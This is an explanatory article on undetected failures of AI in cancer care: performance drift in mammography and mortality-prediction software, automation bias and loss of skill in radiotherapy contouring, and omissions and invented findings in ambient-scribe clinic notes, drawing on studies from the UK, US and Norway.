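# Silent failures of clinical AI in cancer care: drift, hallucination, automation bias and loss of skill

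## What makes an AI failure silent in cancer care

Artificial intelligence (AI) software now does routine work at many stages of cancer care. It scores mammograms, highlights possible growths during colonoscopy, drafts clinic notes and outlines organs on the scans used to plan radiotherapy. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, listed more than 1,400 AI-enabled devices across all of medicine, according to *Artificial intelligence in oncology* (Colliver, Parisini and colleagues, 2026). Most approved oncology tools do one narrow task, and a clinician usually has to approve the result.

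That arrangement works only if the clinician notices when the software is wrong. A silent failure is an AI error, or a decline in an AI's performance, that produces no alarm and no output that looks wrong. For example, an outline of the oesophagus may be smooth and anatomically sensible but stop two centimetres short, or a well-written clinic note may contain the wrong drug dose. By contrast, a program that crashes stops the work, and staff do the task by hand. Missing slices or a hole in an organ outline, both listed as errors in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), are usually visible at a glance.

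### Where the tools enter

When a woman in her fifties attends routine breast screening, AI software may score her mammogram for suspicion of cancer. The EDITH trial is testing such software in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The radiologists who read the images decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they do, she may have a biopsy, and a pathologist examines the tissue and signs the report. AI tools for reading tissue slides are already in use for prostate cancer. Tools for other cancers include GI Genius, which marks possible adenomas (precancerous growths) on the live video of a colonoscopy. The endoscopist decides what to remove.

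An ambient scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it, may be running at the patient's first oncology appointment. It uses a large language model (LLM), an AI model that generates text. The oncologist edits the draft and signs it. LLMs can also summarise the patient's records for a tumour board, the meeting at which specialists from several disciplines agree on a treatment. Carlos Cardenas and Mark Waddle wrote in the spring 2026 issue of ASTROnews, the magazine of the American Society for Radiation Oncology, that the difficulty in such meetings is often assembling knowledge rather than lacking it. The summary itself may never be signed, but it affects the patient through whatever the board decides after reading it.

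Next she has radiotherapy. *Segmentation for pelvic malignancies in radiation oncology practice* estimates that nearly half of all cancer patients need it at some point. She first has a planning CT scan, then someone outlines the relevant organs on it, someone reviews the outlines, and planners design the treatment. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring on radiotherapy* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) traced these steps for 626 patients in eight NHS departments. AI cut the outlining of healthy organs from a median of three days to the same day, but the time from scan to first treatment stayed about the same.

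The AI also changed who checked the outlines. Clinical oncologists, the UK doctors who give both radiotherapy and cancer drugs, reviewed all the manual outlines but did the first review of only 38% of the AI outlines. Dosimetrists, who design dose plans, did the first review of 43%, and therapeutic radiographers, who deliver the treatment, did 14%. Local rules permit this delegation, and whoever approves an outline is responsible for its use.

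During treatment, staff take images to confirm that she is lying in the right position. Some departments also adapt the plan to her anatomy on the day. Software redraws the outlines while she waits, so the reviewer has only minutes to check them.

### Contours and the dose plan

The outlines are called contours, and drawing them with software is called auto-segmentation. Drawing them by hand is slow, taking up to 108 minutes for six head and neck organs according to *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy*. Contours around the disease define the target volumes, which start from the visible tumour and add tissue that may contain microscopic spread, then a margin for movement and positioning error. Contours around healthy organs near the tumour define the organs at risk, where planners must limit the radiation dose. Planning software then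 searches for a beam arrangement that gives the target its prescribed dose and keeps each organ under its limit.

The software takes the contours as given. If a contour leaves out part of an organ, no dose limit protects that part. If it is too large, the planner may reduce the dose to the tumour in order to spare tissue that didn't need sparing. An error of a few millimetres can change the treatment close to the target, where the dose drops steeply, but may change nothing where the dose is low and even. Wide margins used to absorb some of these errors, but daily imaging has allowed departments to shrink the margins, and the Royal College of Radiologists cautions against continuing to rely on them for protection.

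### Drift, hallucination, automation bias and loss of skill

Data drift is a change in patients, equipment or practice that makes the data an AI receives differ from the data its developers built or tuned it on. The software runs as before, but its results get worse. A scanner update that changes image reconstruction can cause this, and a hospital may install one without considering its effect on the contouring software that uses those images.

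A hallucination is content in an AI's output that its source does not support, whether that source is a conversation, a chart or the medical literature. An LLM writes invented findings in the same fluent clinical prose as true ones, so readers cannot identify them by style. Omissions, where the output leaves out relevant information from the source, can be even harder to spot because nothing in the output shows that information is missing.

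Both of these are faults in the tool, but the person checking it can also fail. Automation bias means following an automated suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Anchoring is a weaker effect, in which the reviewer adjusts the suggestion but still ends up closer to it than they would have without seeing it. For example, an oncologist who would have drawn an edge five millimetres outside the AI's line might move the line out by only two millimetres and approve it.

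Loss of skill develops more slowly. Deskilling means that clinicians lose a skill because they use it less, while never-skilling means that trainees never acquire it because AI does the task from the start. A reviewer affected by automation bias could have caught the error, but one who lacks the skill may look carefully and still miss it. For this reason, the Royal College of Radiologists suggests that clinicians contour some cases by hand and asks departments to keep manual cases for trainees. It also treats reviewing AI contours as a separate skill that needs its own training, because the software makes different mistakes than colleagues do.

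### The errors that reach the patient

Drift and hallucination add to the errors that the software makes. Automation bias and loss of skill reduce the share that a reviewer removes. A simple relation connects them:

*errors reaching the patient = the AI's error rate × (1 − the share of errors the reviewer catches)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software makes a significant error in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. Then 10 in every 1,000 patients receive care based on an uncorrected error. If drift raises the error rate to 8% and reviewers' growing trust in the software lowers the share they catch to 60%, the number rises to 32 in every 1,000. Neither change would look dramatic to the people working with the tool, even though together they more than triple the number of patients affected.

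The relation leaves out later safeguards, such as a physicist's check of the plan, and any new mistakes the reviewer introduces. It also counts trivial and dangerous errors equally. The two factors can also change together. The Royal College of Radiologists describes "review fatigue", in which users grow so familiar with a system that they stop reporting a fault even as it becomes more common. Slow drift could therefore raise the error rate and, at the same time, reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch.

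Hospitals seldom know either number. Measuring an error rate requires correct answers, and ordinary care does not supply one for every case. In breast screening, the answer may come a year or two after a negative examination as an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed before the next examination is due. For contours, there may be no single right answer, because experts draw the same organ differently.

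Testing before use can miss silent failures. The college recommends testing at least 20 local cases for each clinical protocol. Twenty cases will expose a system that is generally poor at contouring an organ, but a fault that spoils one contour in 200 has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing among them. Developers' test results are also limited. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says many AI devices have undergone mainly retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing clinical conditions.

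Hospitals tend to measure an AI system's performance less after installing it. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report that most AI systems deployed in radiology lack robust performance monitoring, and that the monitoring that exists relies mostly on retrospective review of small, hand-labelled samples. For contouring, the college advises re-running the software on a library of known scans at least once a year and after any change in the imaging system. Only two of the departments that Inverarity and colleagues studied reported an audit after they adopted AI.

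The share of errors that reviewers catch is harder to measure than the error rate, because a record of corrections contains only the errors that somebody caught. In the same NHS study, first reviewers left 15.9% of the AI's contour sets unedited and made only minor edits to another 64.4%. An unedited set may be correct or may contain an error that the reviewer missed, and the file does not show which. Second reviewers in some departments judged that 13% of 184 sets needed moderate or major edits, but their scores cannot separate missed errors from differences of opinion. Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting known errors in experiments, but this is not part of routine clinical work.

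### Why cancer care is exposed

Much of this would apply to AI in any specialty, but late corrections are harder in cancer treatment. Doctors cannot reverse a dose of radiation or a mastectomy. A contour error may also expose the same strip of bowel or spinal cord to the beam over many sessions, because each session can use the same plan.

The harm can then take years to appear, as with radiation damage to the heart or a tumour that regrows at the edge of a target volume drawn too small. The regrowth may look like an ordinary treatment failure. By that time few people would think to check the original outline, so they miss the feedback that might have exposed the software's error.

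Oncology also changes quickly. The number of approved treatments and combinations keeps rising, and doctors group patients by more and more biomarkers, the measurable features of a tumour that guide the choice of drug. An LLM's answer can be out of date and still read well. Contouring rules also vary by treatment and change over time. UK departments outline only the heart for conventional radiotherapy to the oesophagus, but need to outline both the heart and the pulmonary artery for high-precision treatment of the lung. A clinical trial may introduce a new organ at risk before there are any data to train the software on.

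The length of cancer records also makes AI summaries both attractive and slow to check. Patients go through a long series of consultations, tests and treatments, and *Artificial intelligence across the cancer care continuum* describes the work of documenting and digesting it all as competing with clinical work. A summary is meant to spare clinicians from reading the full record, but they have to read it to check the summary thoroughly.

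The people who do the checking are short of time. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Oncology Census 2025* estimates that the UK has 17% fewer consultant clinical oncologists than it needs. Over the previous five years the number of drug regimens grew by 5.2% a year and the consultant workforce by 3.6%.

### How many clinicians use these tools

The same census gives the most reliable adoption figure, because every UK cancer centre answered it. Data collection began in October 2025, and 81% of centres were using AI to contour tumours or organs at risk. The share using AI of any kind ranged from all centres in Wales to half of those in Northern Ireland. Some 35% used AI to check treatment plans. AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* reported from the census data that 26% used it to draft reports. A year earlier, 63% of centres had used AI for any purpose. In 2025, 75% of UK radiology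 departments used AI, and 58% used it to pick out features on scans.

American figures are less reliable. Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, surveyed 80 radiation oncology professionals between July and November 2025 and found that 85% used AI, with nearly nine in ten of those users using it for contouring. They recruited through a medical physics mailing list and a conference, which probably inflated the result.

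US hospitals have adopted ambient scribes quickly. Of 2,784 hospitals that use Epic, a widely used electronic record system, 62% had adopted one by 2025, according to Rollins School of Public Health's *New Study Finds Nearly Two-Thirds of U.S. Hospitals Using Epic Have Adopted*. But adoption is a weak guide to how often clinicians use the scribe. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes a large academic health system that offered one to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025. By the end of March, about a fifth of visit notes included its output. In a spring 2025 survey reported in *Listening in*, 27% of the 63 orthopaedic oncologists who responded, nearly all of them in the US, used a scribe. The response rate was 16%.

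The use of general-purpose LLMs is the hardest to count, since clinicians can open one without asking anybody. *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, a 2026 national survey in Luxembourg, received responses from 25 of 42 eligible physicians. All 25 had used an LLM for some purpose, and five had used one to support clinical decisions. The Association of Cancer Care Centers, a US organisation, surveyed 168 cancer programme staff between May and August 2025. It found that 55% were using AI tools their employers had never approved, and 14% had received formal AI training for their role. Four in five worried that over-reliance on AI would weaken clinical judgement or skills. Of the 90 respondents involved with AI at their organisations, only 19% said their employer had established clear accountability for AI-related decisions or errors.

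## Breast screening in Scotland: an equipment upgrade shifts the AI's results

The UK invites women aged 50 to 70 to breast screening every three years. Two readers examine each set of mammograms, and if they disagree, a third decides whether to recall the woman. In 2023 researchers from the University of Aberdeen and NHS Grampian, the health service for the Aberdeen area, published a test of whether AI could share this work. They used Mia, a commercial product from the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies, to analyse 55,916 screening examinations from April 2016 to March 2019. The women had been screened years earlier, so the AI's output did not affect their care.

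Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and a score at or above a threshold counts as a recommendation to recall. Kheiron set this threshold at 0.1117 before the study. In Grampian, applying that threshold would have meant recalling 47.7% of the women, whereas the human readers recalled 5.0%.

Mia still ranked the women well. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.95, which means that it would score a randomly chosen woman with a cancer found at screening higher than a randomly chosen woman without one about 95% of the time. The problem was where the threshold fell among those scores. All five of Grampian's mammography machines were the same model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had never evaluated Mia on images from that model, although it had used images from an older Hologic machine.

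The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 local examinations to work out a new threshold. Results at the first new threshold, 0.2938, showed that the AI's recall rate had jumped and stayed high on four of the five machines, on a date that differed from machine to machine. Information stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the mammography machine's software. Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade and from 23.8% to 38.6% afterwards.

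Nobody updated Mia during the study. The human readers were also steady, with the first reader's monthly recall rate ranging from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it. The staggered dates are the best evidence that the upgrade caused the shift, because a change in the women attending would have been unlikely to coincide with the upgrade of each machine.

Kheiron then set a threshold of 0.2712 for images taken before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images taken after it. The researchers tested both thresholds on 45,444 examinations that Kheiron had not used to set them.

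| Who or what decides | Women recalled | Screen-detected cancers flagged, of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, a threshold for each software version | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

At the new thresholds, Mia missed 21 cancers it would have flagged at the old one, but it recommended recall for about 16,000 fewer women. Its recall rate, 13.0%, was still above the 9% that the UK programme accepts from human double reading. Mia would also have recalled 47 of 138 women who later had an interval cancer. Recalling 13% of women at random would have included about 18 of them, so Mia did better than chance, though further tests after a recall might not have found the tumour. Reviewers had sorted only some of these cancers by how visible they had been at screening. Of those, Mia flagged all three that were clearly visible on the earlier mammogram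 and 15 of the 56 where the reviewers could see nothing.

The study tested one product at one centre. Two of the researchers worked for Kheiron, but academic staff did the evaluation in a secure system that the company could not access.

### How an upgrade moves the scores

Before a mammography machine displays an image, its software processes the detector's raw readings to suit the human eye, reducing noise, sharpening edges and adjusting contrast. AI companies mostly train their products on these processed images because hospitals rarely keep the raw ones, as Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) explain in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*. Upgrading this software can therefore change what the AI receives even when the breast, the radiographer and the machine stay the same. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, the Grampian upgrade changed the sharpness of the images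 in a way people could hardly see.

It is still unclear which feature of the upgrade raised the scores. The Grampian researchers recorded a move from version 1.7 to 1.8, but Mackenzie and colleagues identify the upgrade as version 1.10.0.412. The release notes for that version list a higher dose for small breasts and an optional change to the appearance of the breast's edge.

An invented example shows why a fixed threshold is so sensitive to equipment upgrades. Six women attend screening, and the AI recommends recall for any score of 0.30 or more. One upgrade adds 0.10 to every score, and another subtracts 0.10.

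| Woman | Score before | After an upward shift | After a downward shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Healthy | 0.22 | **0.32** | 0.12 |
| Healthy | 0.26 | **0.36** | 0.16 |
| Healthy | **0.34** | **0.44** | 0.24 |
| Small cancer | **0.37** | **0.47** | 0.27 |
| Large cancer | **0.80** | **0.90** | **0.70** |

Bold scores lead to a recall. Before the upgrade, the AI recalls three women, including both with cancer. It recalls five after the upward shift, but only one after the downward shift, when it misses the small cancer. The six women rank in the same order in every column, so the AUC is identical and doesn't reveal the change in recalls. Moving the threshold to 0.40 in the upward case, or to 0.20 in the downward case, restores the original three recalls. Real upgrades don't change every score by the same amount, but in Grampian the ranking stayed stable enough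 for a new threshold to work.

Staff would notice the upward shift quickly, because somebody has to review every recall. If a machine screens 75 women a week and the AI normally recalls 10% of them, there are seven or eight recalls to review. If the rate triples, there are 22 or 23.

A downward shift looks like an improvement because it means fewer recalls and less work, and the missed cancers are too few to stand out. Screening in Grampian found 450 cancers in three years, or about three a week. If Mia flagged 80% of them instead of 91%, it would miss roughly one more cancer every three weeks.

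How many of those cancers go undiagnosed depends on who else reads the images. Two human readers would still find most of them. If the AI replaces the second reader, the first reader can still flag a cancer that the AI misses, and a third person then settles the disagreement. Assuming that a low AI score doesn't sway the first reader, the cancers at risk are those that the first reader would have missed anyway. They are found either between screenings, as interval cancers, or at the next screening three years later. By then people may have forgotten the upgrade, which makes the connection hard to spot.

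### The same machine, a different AI

Google's mammography AI also gave different results on different X-ray machines. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested it on 115,973 past examinations from five English screening services. The AI recalled 6.3% of women whose images came from the older Hologic Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those whose images came from the newer Selenia Dimensions, the machine used in Grampian. This is weaker evidence that the machine caused the difference than the timing of the Grampian upgrade, because different women were screened on each machine. But it makes it less likely that the Grampian result was specific to one AI product.

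The researchers then ran the AI on new examinations at two London services in the winter of 2023–24, without letting it influence care. They had set its thresholds mainly on images from 2016. After about two weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Follow-up results were years away, so the team used the recall rate as a stand-in and raised the thresholds. The AI's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service but only to 10% at the second, where it still missed the team's target of no more than two percentage points above the first reader's rate.

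The new machines explain only part of the shift. Over those eight years, the human readers had also become less likely to recall women, and the mix of cases had changed. The AI ranked breasts equally well in both periods, with an AUC of 0.98.

### Freezing the equipment

Some of the same researchers used a newer version of Mia in live screening in Grampian between February and October 2023. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women. Two people read every mammogram as usual, and other readers reviewed any case that the AI flagged for recall but the first two had not recalled. The other readers did 1,345 of these reviews, recalled 55 more women and found 11 more cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading.

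Because of the earlier finding, the service paused all hardware and software changes to its mammography machines during the study. Kheiron also recommended recalibrating the threshold before the start, but time and governance rules did not allow it, so the team used thresholds from the old data. The AI recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues could not tell whether the difference was natural variation or the effect of a machine software change shortly before the study began, which might have left the threshold out of date.

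They also found a silent failure unrelated to the AI's scores. An old coding error in the hospital's IT system logged mammographers out after 30 idle minutes, so the images of 4,992 women never reached the AI. These women still had the normal two human readings. The gap would matter much more in a service that had come to depend on the AI as a reader.

A pause is practical for eight months but not for the life of a screening programme. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 UK mammography systems in 2023 and early 2024. They found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of the machine software, and several styles of image processing. One screening unit seemed to have processing settings that no other unit in the country used. On Siemens machines, the radiation dose, which affects how grainy an image looks, ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard. The audit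 did not measure how these differences affected any AI, but it shows many ways in which a threshold set on one machine could be wrong for another.

The available training data lag behind the equipment in clinics because an examination counts as normal only after a clear follow-up, which takes years. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a collection of about 40,000 mammography studies, nearly 46% of which came from a single software configuration of an old machine, the Lorad Selenia.

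### Changed inputs, changed outcomes, changed software

Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, distinguish drift over time from drift between settings. Grampian had both kinds. Mia's preset threshold failed because Grampian's machines differed from those on which Kheiron had tested it, and the later jump in Mia's results came from a change at the same site.

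Covariate shift is a change in a model's inputs, such as older patients or sharper images, while concept drift is a change in how those inputs relate to outcomes. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, name both as causes of decline in machine learning models. Concept drift would occur, for example, if a new drug halved the death rate for one type of lung cancer, because a model trained on earlier patients would then predict too many deaths. The patients' ages and tumour stages may not have changed, so checking the inputs would not reveal the problem. The two types are harder to separate in imaging, where an upgrade that changes the images may also change which tissue a given pattern of pixels represents.

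The vendor can also change the AI. A clinic with a fixed threshold then faces the same problem, although this is not strictly data drift because the patients and machines are unchanged. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of the commercial product Transpara on 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. Transpara sorts examinations into ten risk categories, with 10 the highest.

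The newer version was better overall. It put 689 of 737 screen-detected cancers in category 10, compared with 642 for the older version. But radiologists had already found these cancers without the AI. Among 200 interval cancers, the number in category 10 fell from 90 to 89.

Although the total barely changed, the update moved 23 interval cancers into category 10 and 24 out of it. It also moved 11 screen-detected cancers out of category 10, including three that both radiologists had rated as at least moderately suspicious. Of 3,071 women whom the programme had recalled and found to be free of cancer, the older version placed 774 in category 10 and the newer one placed 963.

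These categories can decide who gets a second reader. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial that used the older version, two radiologists read category 10 examinations and one read the rest. If a clinic that worked this way installed the update, some examinations with cancer would go from one reader to two, and others from two to one. Larsen and colleagues studied one product on one make of machine, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

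A UK comparison published in 2025 was more reassuring. Researchers tested two successive versions of Lunit Insight MMG on 600 difficult cases from PERFORMS, the scheme the NHS uses to assess its mammogram readers. The AUC was 0.93 for the older version and 0.94 for the newer, a difference that could easily be chance. The newer version detected 88.7% of the cancers, compared with 83.2% for more than 1,200 human readers who took the same tests. The human figures may not reflect clinical performance, because people who know that a test set is full of cancers tend to recall more freely than they would in a clinic.

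Regulators have made it easier for vendors to issue updates. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes the FDA's final recommendations on predetermined change control plans. Under such a plan, a manufacturer sets out changes in advance and can then make them without a new approval. The manufacturer must also describe how it will collect data and retrain the model, and must monitor quality in real use.

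### Models that predict who will die

Drift also affects software that analyses health records instead of images. When COVID-19 arrived, a large US cancer centre was already using an algorithm called Conversation Connect to predict which outpatients with cancer were likely to die within 180 days. When the predicted risk was 10% or more, the system prompted the clinician to consider discussing the patient's wishes for future care.

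The researchers compared 237,336 patient visits from before and during the pandemic. The share of visits that the algorithm flagged as high-risk fell from 34.7% to 28.2%, although overall mortality was similar. Among patients who died within 180 days, the share it had not flagged (the false negative rate) rose from 41.0% to 57.5%. This is a real case of the downward shift described in the mammography example, with fewer prompts, less work and more missed patients.

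Missing blood tests were a likely cause. Patients had more video appointments and fewer tests, and the share of visits with no preceding blood test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. Late in the pandemic period, the algorithm's average predicted risk was 14.0% with test results and 1.5% without them. Before the pandemic, patients without recent tests were often those nobody was worried about, but during it they may simply have stayed at home.

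*Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the journal account of this work, confirms a substantial and sustained fall in the identification of high-risk patients. It also reports that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. Discrimination, which AUC measures, is the ability to rank patients by risk. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match outcomes. If an algorithm is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk die. Anyone who monitored only these two measures could have missed the fall.

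The US Veterans Health Administration had a similar experience on a much larger scale. Its Care Assessment Needs score ranks more than five million veterans by risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020. Of the veterans in the top tenth, 18.3% were hospitalised or died within 90 days at the start of the period, and 14.3% at the end. This meant about 18,288 more false positives. Accuracy and AUC stayed stable, but calibration worsened among the patients at highest risk.

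The score flags the top tenth by design, so the number of flags could not have revealed the change. Much of the change occurred because outcomes became rarer. The algorithm flagged about 48% of the veterans with an outcome in each year, but the share of veterans who had one fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, so a larger share of the flags were false. The drift still mattered for palliative care, because the agency monitors how many high-risk veterans receive it. Among high-risk veterans who received palliative care, the share of false positives rose from 61% to 69% between 2018 and 2020.

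Neither study shows that models decay at a steady rate. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, before the pandemic. A model for lung adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, stayed accurate even across the pandemic years. In *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality*, Çınar and Adalı (2026) built the model on 87,281 US patients diagnosed from 2018 to 2021 and tested it, unchanged, on 22,012 patients diagnosed in 2022. It predicted that 34.5% would die within a year, and 34.2% did. The AUC was 0.840, and the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious, was 1.031.

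The choice of inputs probably helped. The lung model relies mostly on cancer stage, the patient's age, and tumour size and type, which registries record however the patient gets to the clinic. Conversation Connect depended on blood tests, and the pandemic changed who had them. The lung model also had an easier test, because its training data already included two pandemic years and the researchers followed it for only one year beyond them. No hospital was using it. The result is a good reason to choose stable inputs, but it does little to justify leaving a deployed model unmonitored.

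### Ways to watch for drift

Changes in the inputs can give the earliest warning. Every mammogram has a digital header that records the machine and its software version, and a program could alert staff when a new version appears. The Grampian researchers used this information to trace the jump in the AI's results, but only years afterwards. Headers can also be incomplete or wrong, and each manufacturer stores the details in a different place. Mackenzie and colleagues found up to five combinations of processing settings within one group of software versions, so the images can change even when the version number doesn't.

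Input checks also don't show whether a change is harmful. Ong and colleagues exported the same eye scan in three file formats with only subtle pixel differences, and their software outlined the eye correctly in just one. By contrast, Kolla and colleagues found marked shifts in 19 of the inputs to the veterans' score, but rebuilding the score without the suspect inputs did not reduce the drift.

Monitoring the AI's scores, or the share of patients it flags, measures something closer to the effect on patients and doesn't require knowing who has cancer. It would have revealed the effect of the Grampian upgrade, and it did reveal the problem in London. It works best alongside the human recall rate for the same women. If both rates rise, the patients may have changed, but if only the AI's rises, the AI or its images probably have. Small shifts are harder to detect because rates can vary from week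 to week, as they did substantially in London. Monitoring also misses errors that cancel out. For example, the Transpara update raised the share of examinations in category 10 only from 10.1% to 10.7%, even though 35 cancers dropped out of that category.

A fixed set of cases with known answers, such as PERFORMS, can show within days whether a new version of the AI has got worse at finding cancer. It can't detect changes in the mammography machine, because the stored images never pass through the new processing. To detect those changes, staff have to take new images of an object that stays the same. De Vries and colleagues suggest using realistic breast phantoms, which are artificial breasts made for testing. The phantom commonly used in UK quality checks is not very breast-like and varies from one copy to the next, so a service would need a better one, or at least need to use the same copy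 every time.

Only an audit of outcomes can measure whether the AI flagged the women who had cancer, but an audit is slow and needs data from many women. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring an AI's sensitivity in a group of women to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Grampian would need at least a year to collect that many for its whole population, and far longer for a small ethnic group. Interval cancers take up to three years more to emerge. When the 2023 study appeared, reviewers had still not classified 70 of the 156 interval cancers in the original data because of pandemic delays.

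Many hospitals could not carry out such an audit today. AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice* lists the obstacles in European departments: no standard definition of an audit, little statistical expertise outside academic centres, and too few databases that link the AI's output to patient outcomes. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, asks departments to name one person to be responsible for monitoring and report regularly to the clinical director.

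Moving the threshold fixes the problem when the ranking is intact, as it was in Grampian and London. A service could in principle do this itself, but many centres lack the data and expertise, and Kheiron needed thousands of local examinations to do it for one region. If the ranking has worsened, the developer may have to retrain the model on new data. Ong and colleagues warn that retraining can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model gets better on the new images but loses its ability on the old ones. That is a particular risk in a service like Grampian's, which was using upgraded machines alongside one that had not been upgraded.

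## Ambient scribes: omissions and inventions in clinic notes

An ambient scribe can get a note wrong on the day a clinic installs it, whereas drift does harm only over time or after a change in patients or equipment.

An ambient scribe records the conversation through a microphone, often the one in the clinician's phone. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript and labels who said what. An LLM then writes a structured note from the transcript, which the clinician edits and signs. At Meijer and de Jong's hospital in Amsterdam, the draft appears in the patient's record 15 to 60 seconds after the recording uploads, and the system deletes the audio after a week (*Transforming Cardiology with AI*, 2026).

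### Errors at each step

Drug names are difficult for speech recognition because they are rare in ordinary conversation. In Amsterdam the software turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch word for plant care, and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient was having no fun. Anyone who reads the draft will spot those errors, but other mishearings leave a sensible sentence. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, the physician Rebecca Andrews points out that "do" and "don't" sound alike, and confusing them can reverse the meaning. Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* describes a scribe that recorded a patient as abstaining from alcohol when the patient had two drinks a week, an error the doctor caught. Some physicians now spell out drug names during the visit, or give both the brand and generic names.

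The software can also attach a statement to the wrong person. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Pediatric Hematology—Oncology* (Talman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied a scribe in a US children's cancer and blood disease service, where one clinician found that it occasionally had trouble distinguishing a parent from a patient of the same gender. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, an August 2025 survey of UK general practitioners, the 141 scribe users reported errors most often in consultations with several people (38%) and in complex histories (35%), and many oncology appointments involve both.

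The LLM then condenses a long conversation into a page of notes, and sometimes leaves out a symptom or a decision. It also has no access to anything that nobody said aloud. For example, an oncologist may feel a swollen lymph node and not mention it until later. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a scribe at Gold Coast, an Australian hospital service. A consultant there explained that doctors give patients only a general outline of a scan result, while the patient's general practitioner needs the precise terms.

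Some scribes can also read the patient's chart, which helps them fill in details missing from the conversation. If a patient mentions "a diuretic", Epic's scribe can match it to the furosemide 20 mg on the medication list. But a chart also contains old treatment plans, and a draft that relies on it may repeat a plan the doctor has just changed.

### How an LLM invents a finding

An LLM writes a note one small piece of text at a time. It calculates which continuations are likely based on the transcript, its instructions, what it has written so far and patterns learned from its training text. Usually the transcript determines what comes next. If the transcript is garbled or contains nothing about a topic that clinic notes normally cover, the LLM may fill the gap with text based on the learned patterns.

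If a note template has a heading for allergies and nobody mentioned them during the visit, the correct entry is "not discussed". But most notes have some version of "none known" under that heading, so an ambient scribe may well write that instead. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026) reports this error. A cancer and blood specialist in the study found "none" under allergies in a draft, although no one had asked.

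Invented content of this kind is inherently ordinary, so doctors can easily overlook it. A doctor would stop at a strange finding but expects to see "no known allergies."

Other inventions build on something real. One of Andrews's patients said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded her as vegetarian. Neurologists in Brunner and colleagues' study complained that the software recorded a definite diagnosis when they had been considering several. In Amsterdam, a patient told a cardiologist about a past cancer, and the draft note included advice to continue chemotherapy.

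### One visit, from conversation to chart

The patient in this invented case is having chemotherapy after surgery for bowel cancer. She takes capecitabine tablets and has an infusion of oxaliplatin every three weeks, a combination called CAPOX. Oxaliplatin can damage the nerves in the hands and feet. The damage builds up with each dose and may be permanent.

Before her fifth infusion, the patient tells the oncologist that her fingers are numb and she can no longer do up her buttons. The oncologist decides to hold the oxaliplatin and lower the capecitabine from 1,500 mg to 1,150 mg twice a day. Her husband mentions that he takes metformin for diabetes.

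| Step | What happens | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The oncologist says, "Let's leave out the oxali this time, and take the capecitabine down to eleven-fifty." | None |
| Transcript | "Oxali" becomes "actually". The husband's remark about metformin appears under the patient's name. | Misheard drug, wrong speaker |
| Draft note | "Mild numbness in fingers. Sensation intact. Takes metformin. Continue CAPOX, with capecitabine reduced to 1,150 mg twice daily." | The buttons are missing, the examination is invented, and the held drug is back in the plan |
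| Signature | The oncologist deletes the metformin and signs. | The other errors stay in the chart |

The transcript no longer contained the name of the drug the oncologist wanted to leave out. The chart listed CAPOX, and mid-treatment notes usually contain "continue CAPOX", so that was a likely phrase for the LLM to use. The correct new dose of capecitabine beside it makes the line look carefully considered.

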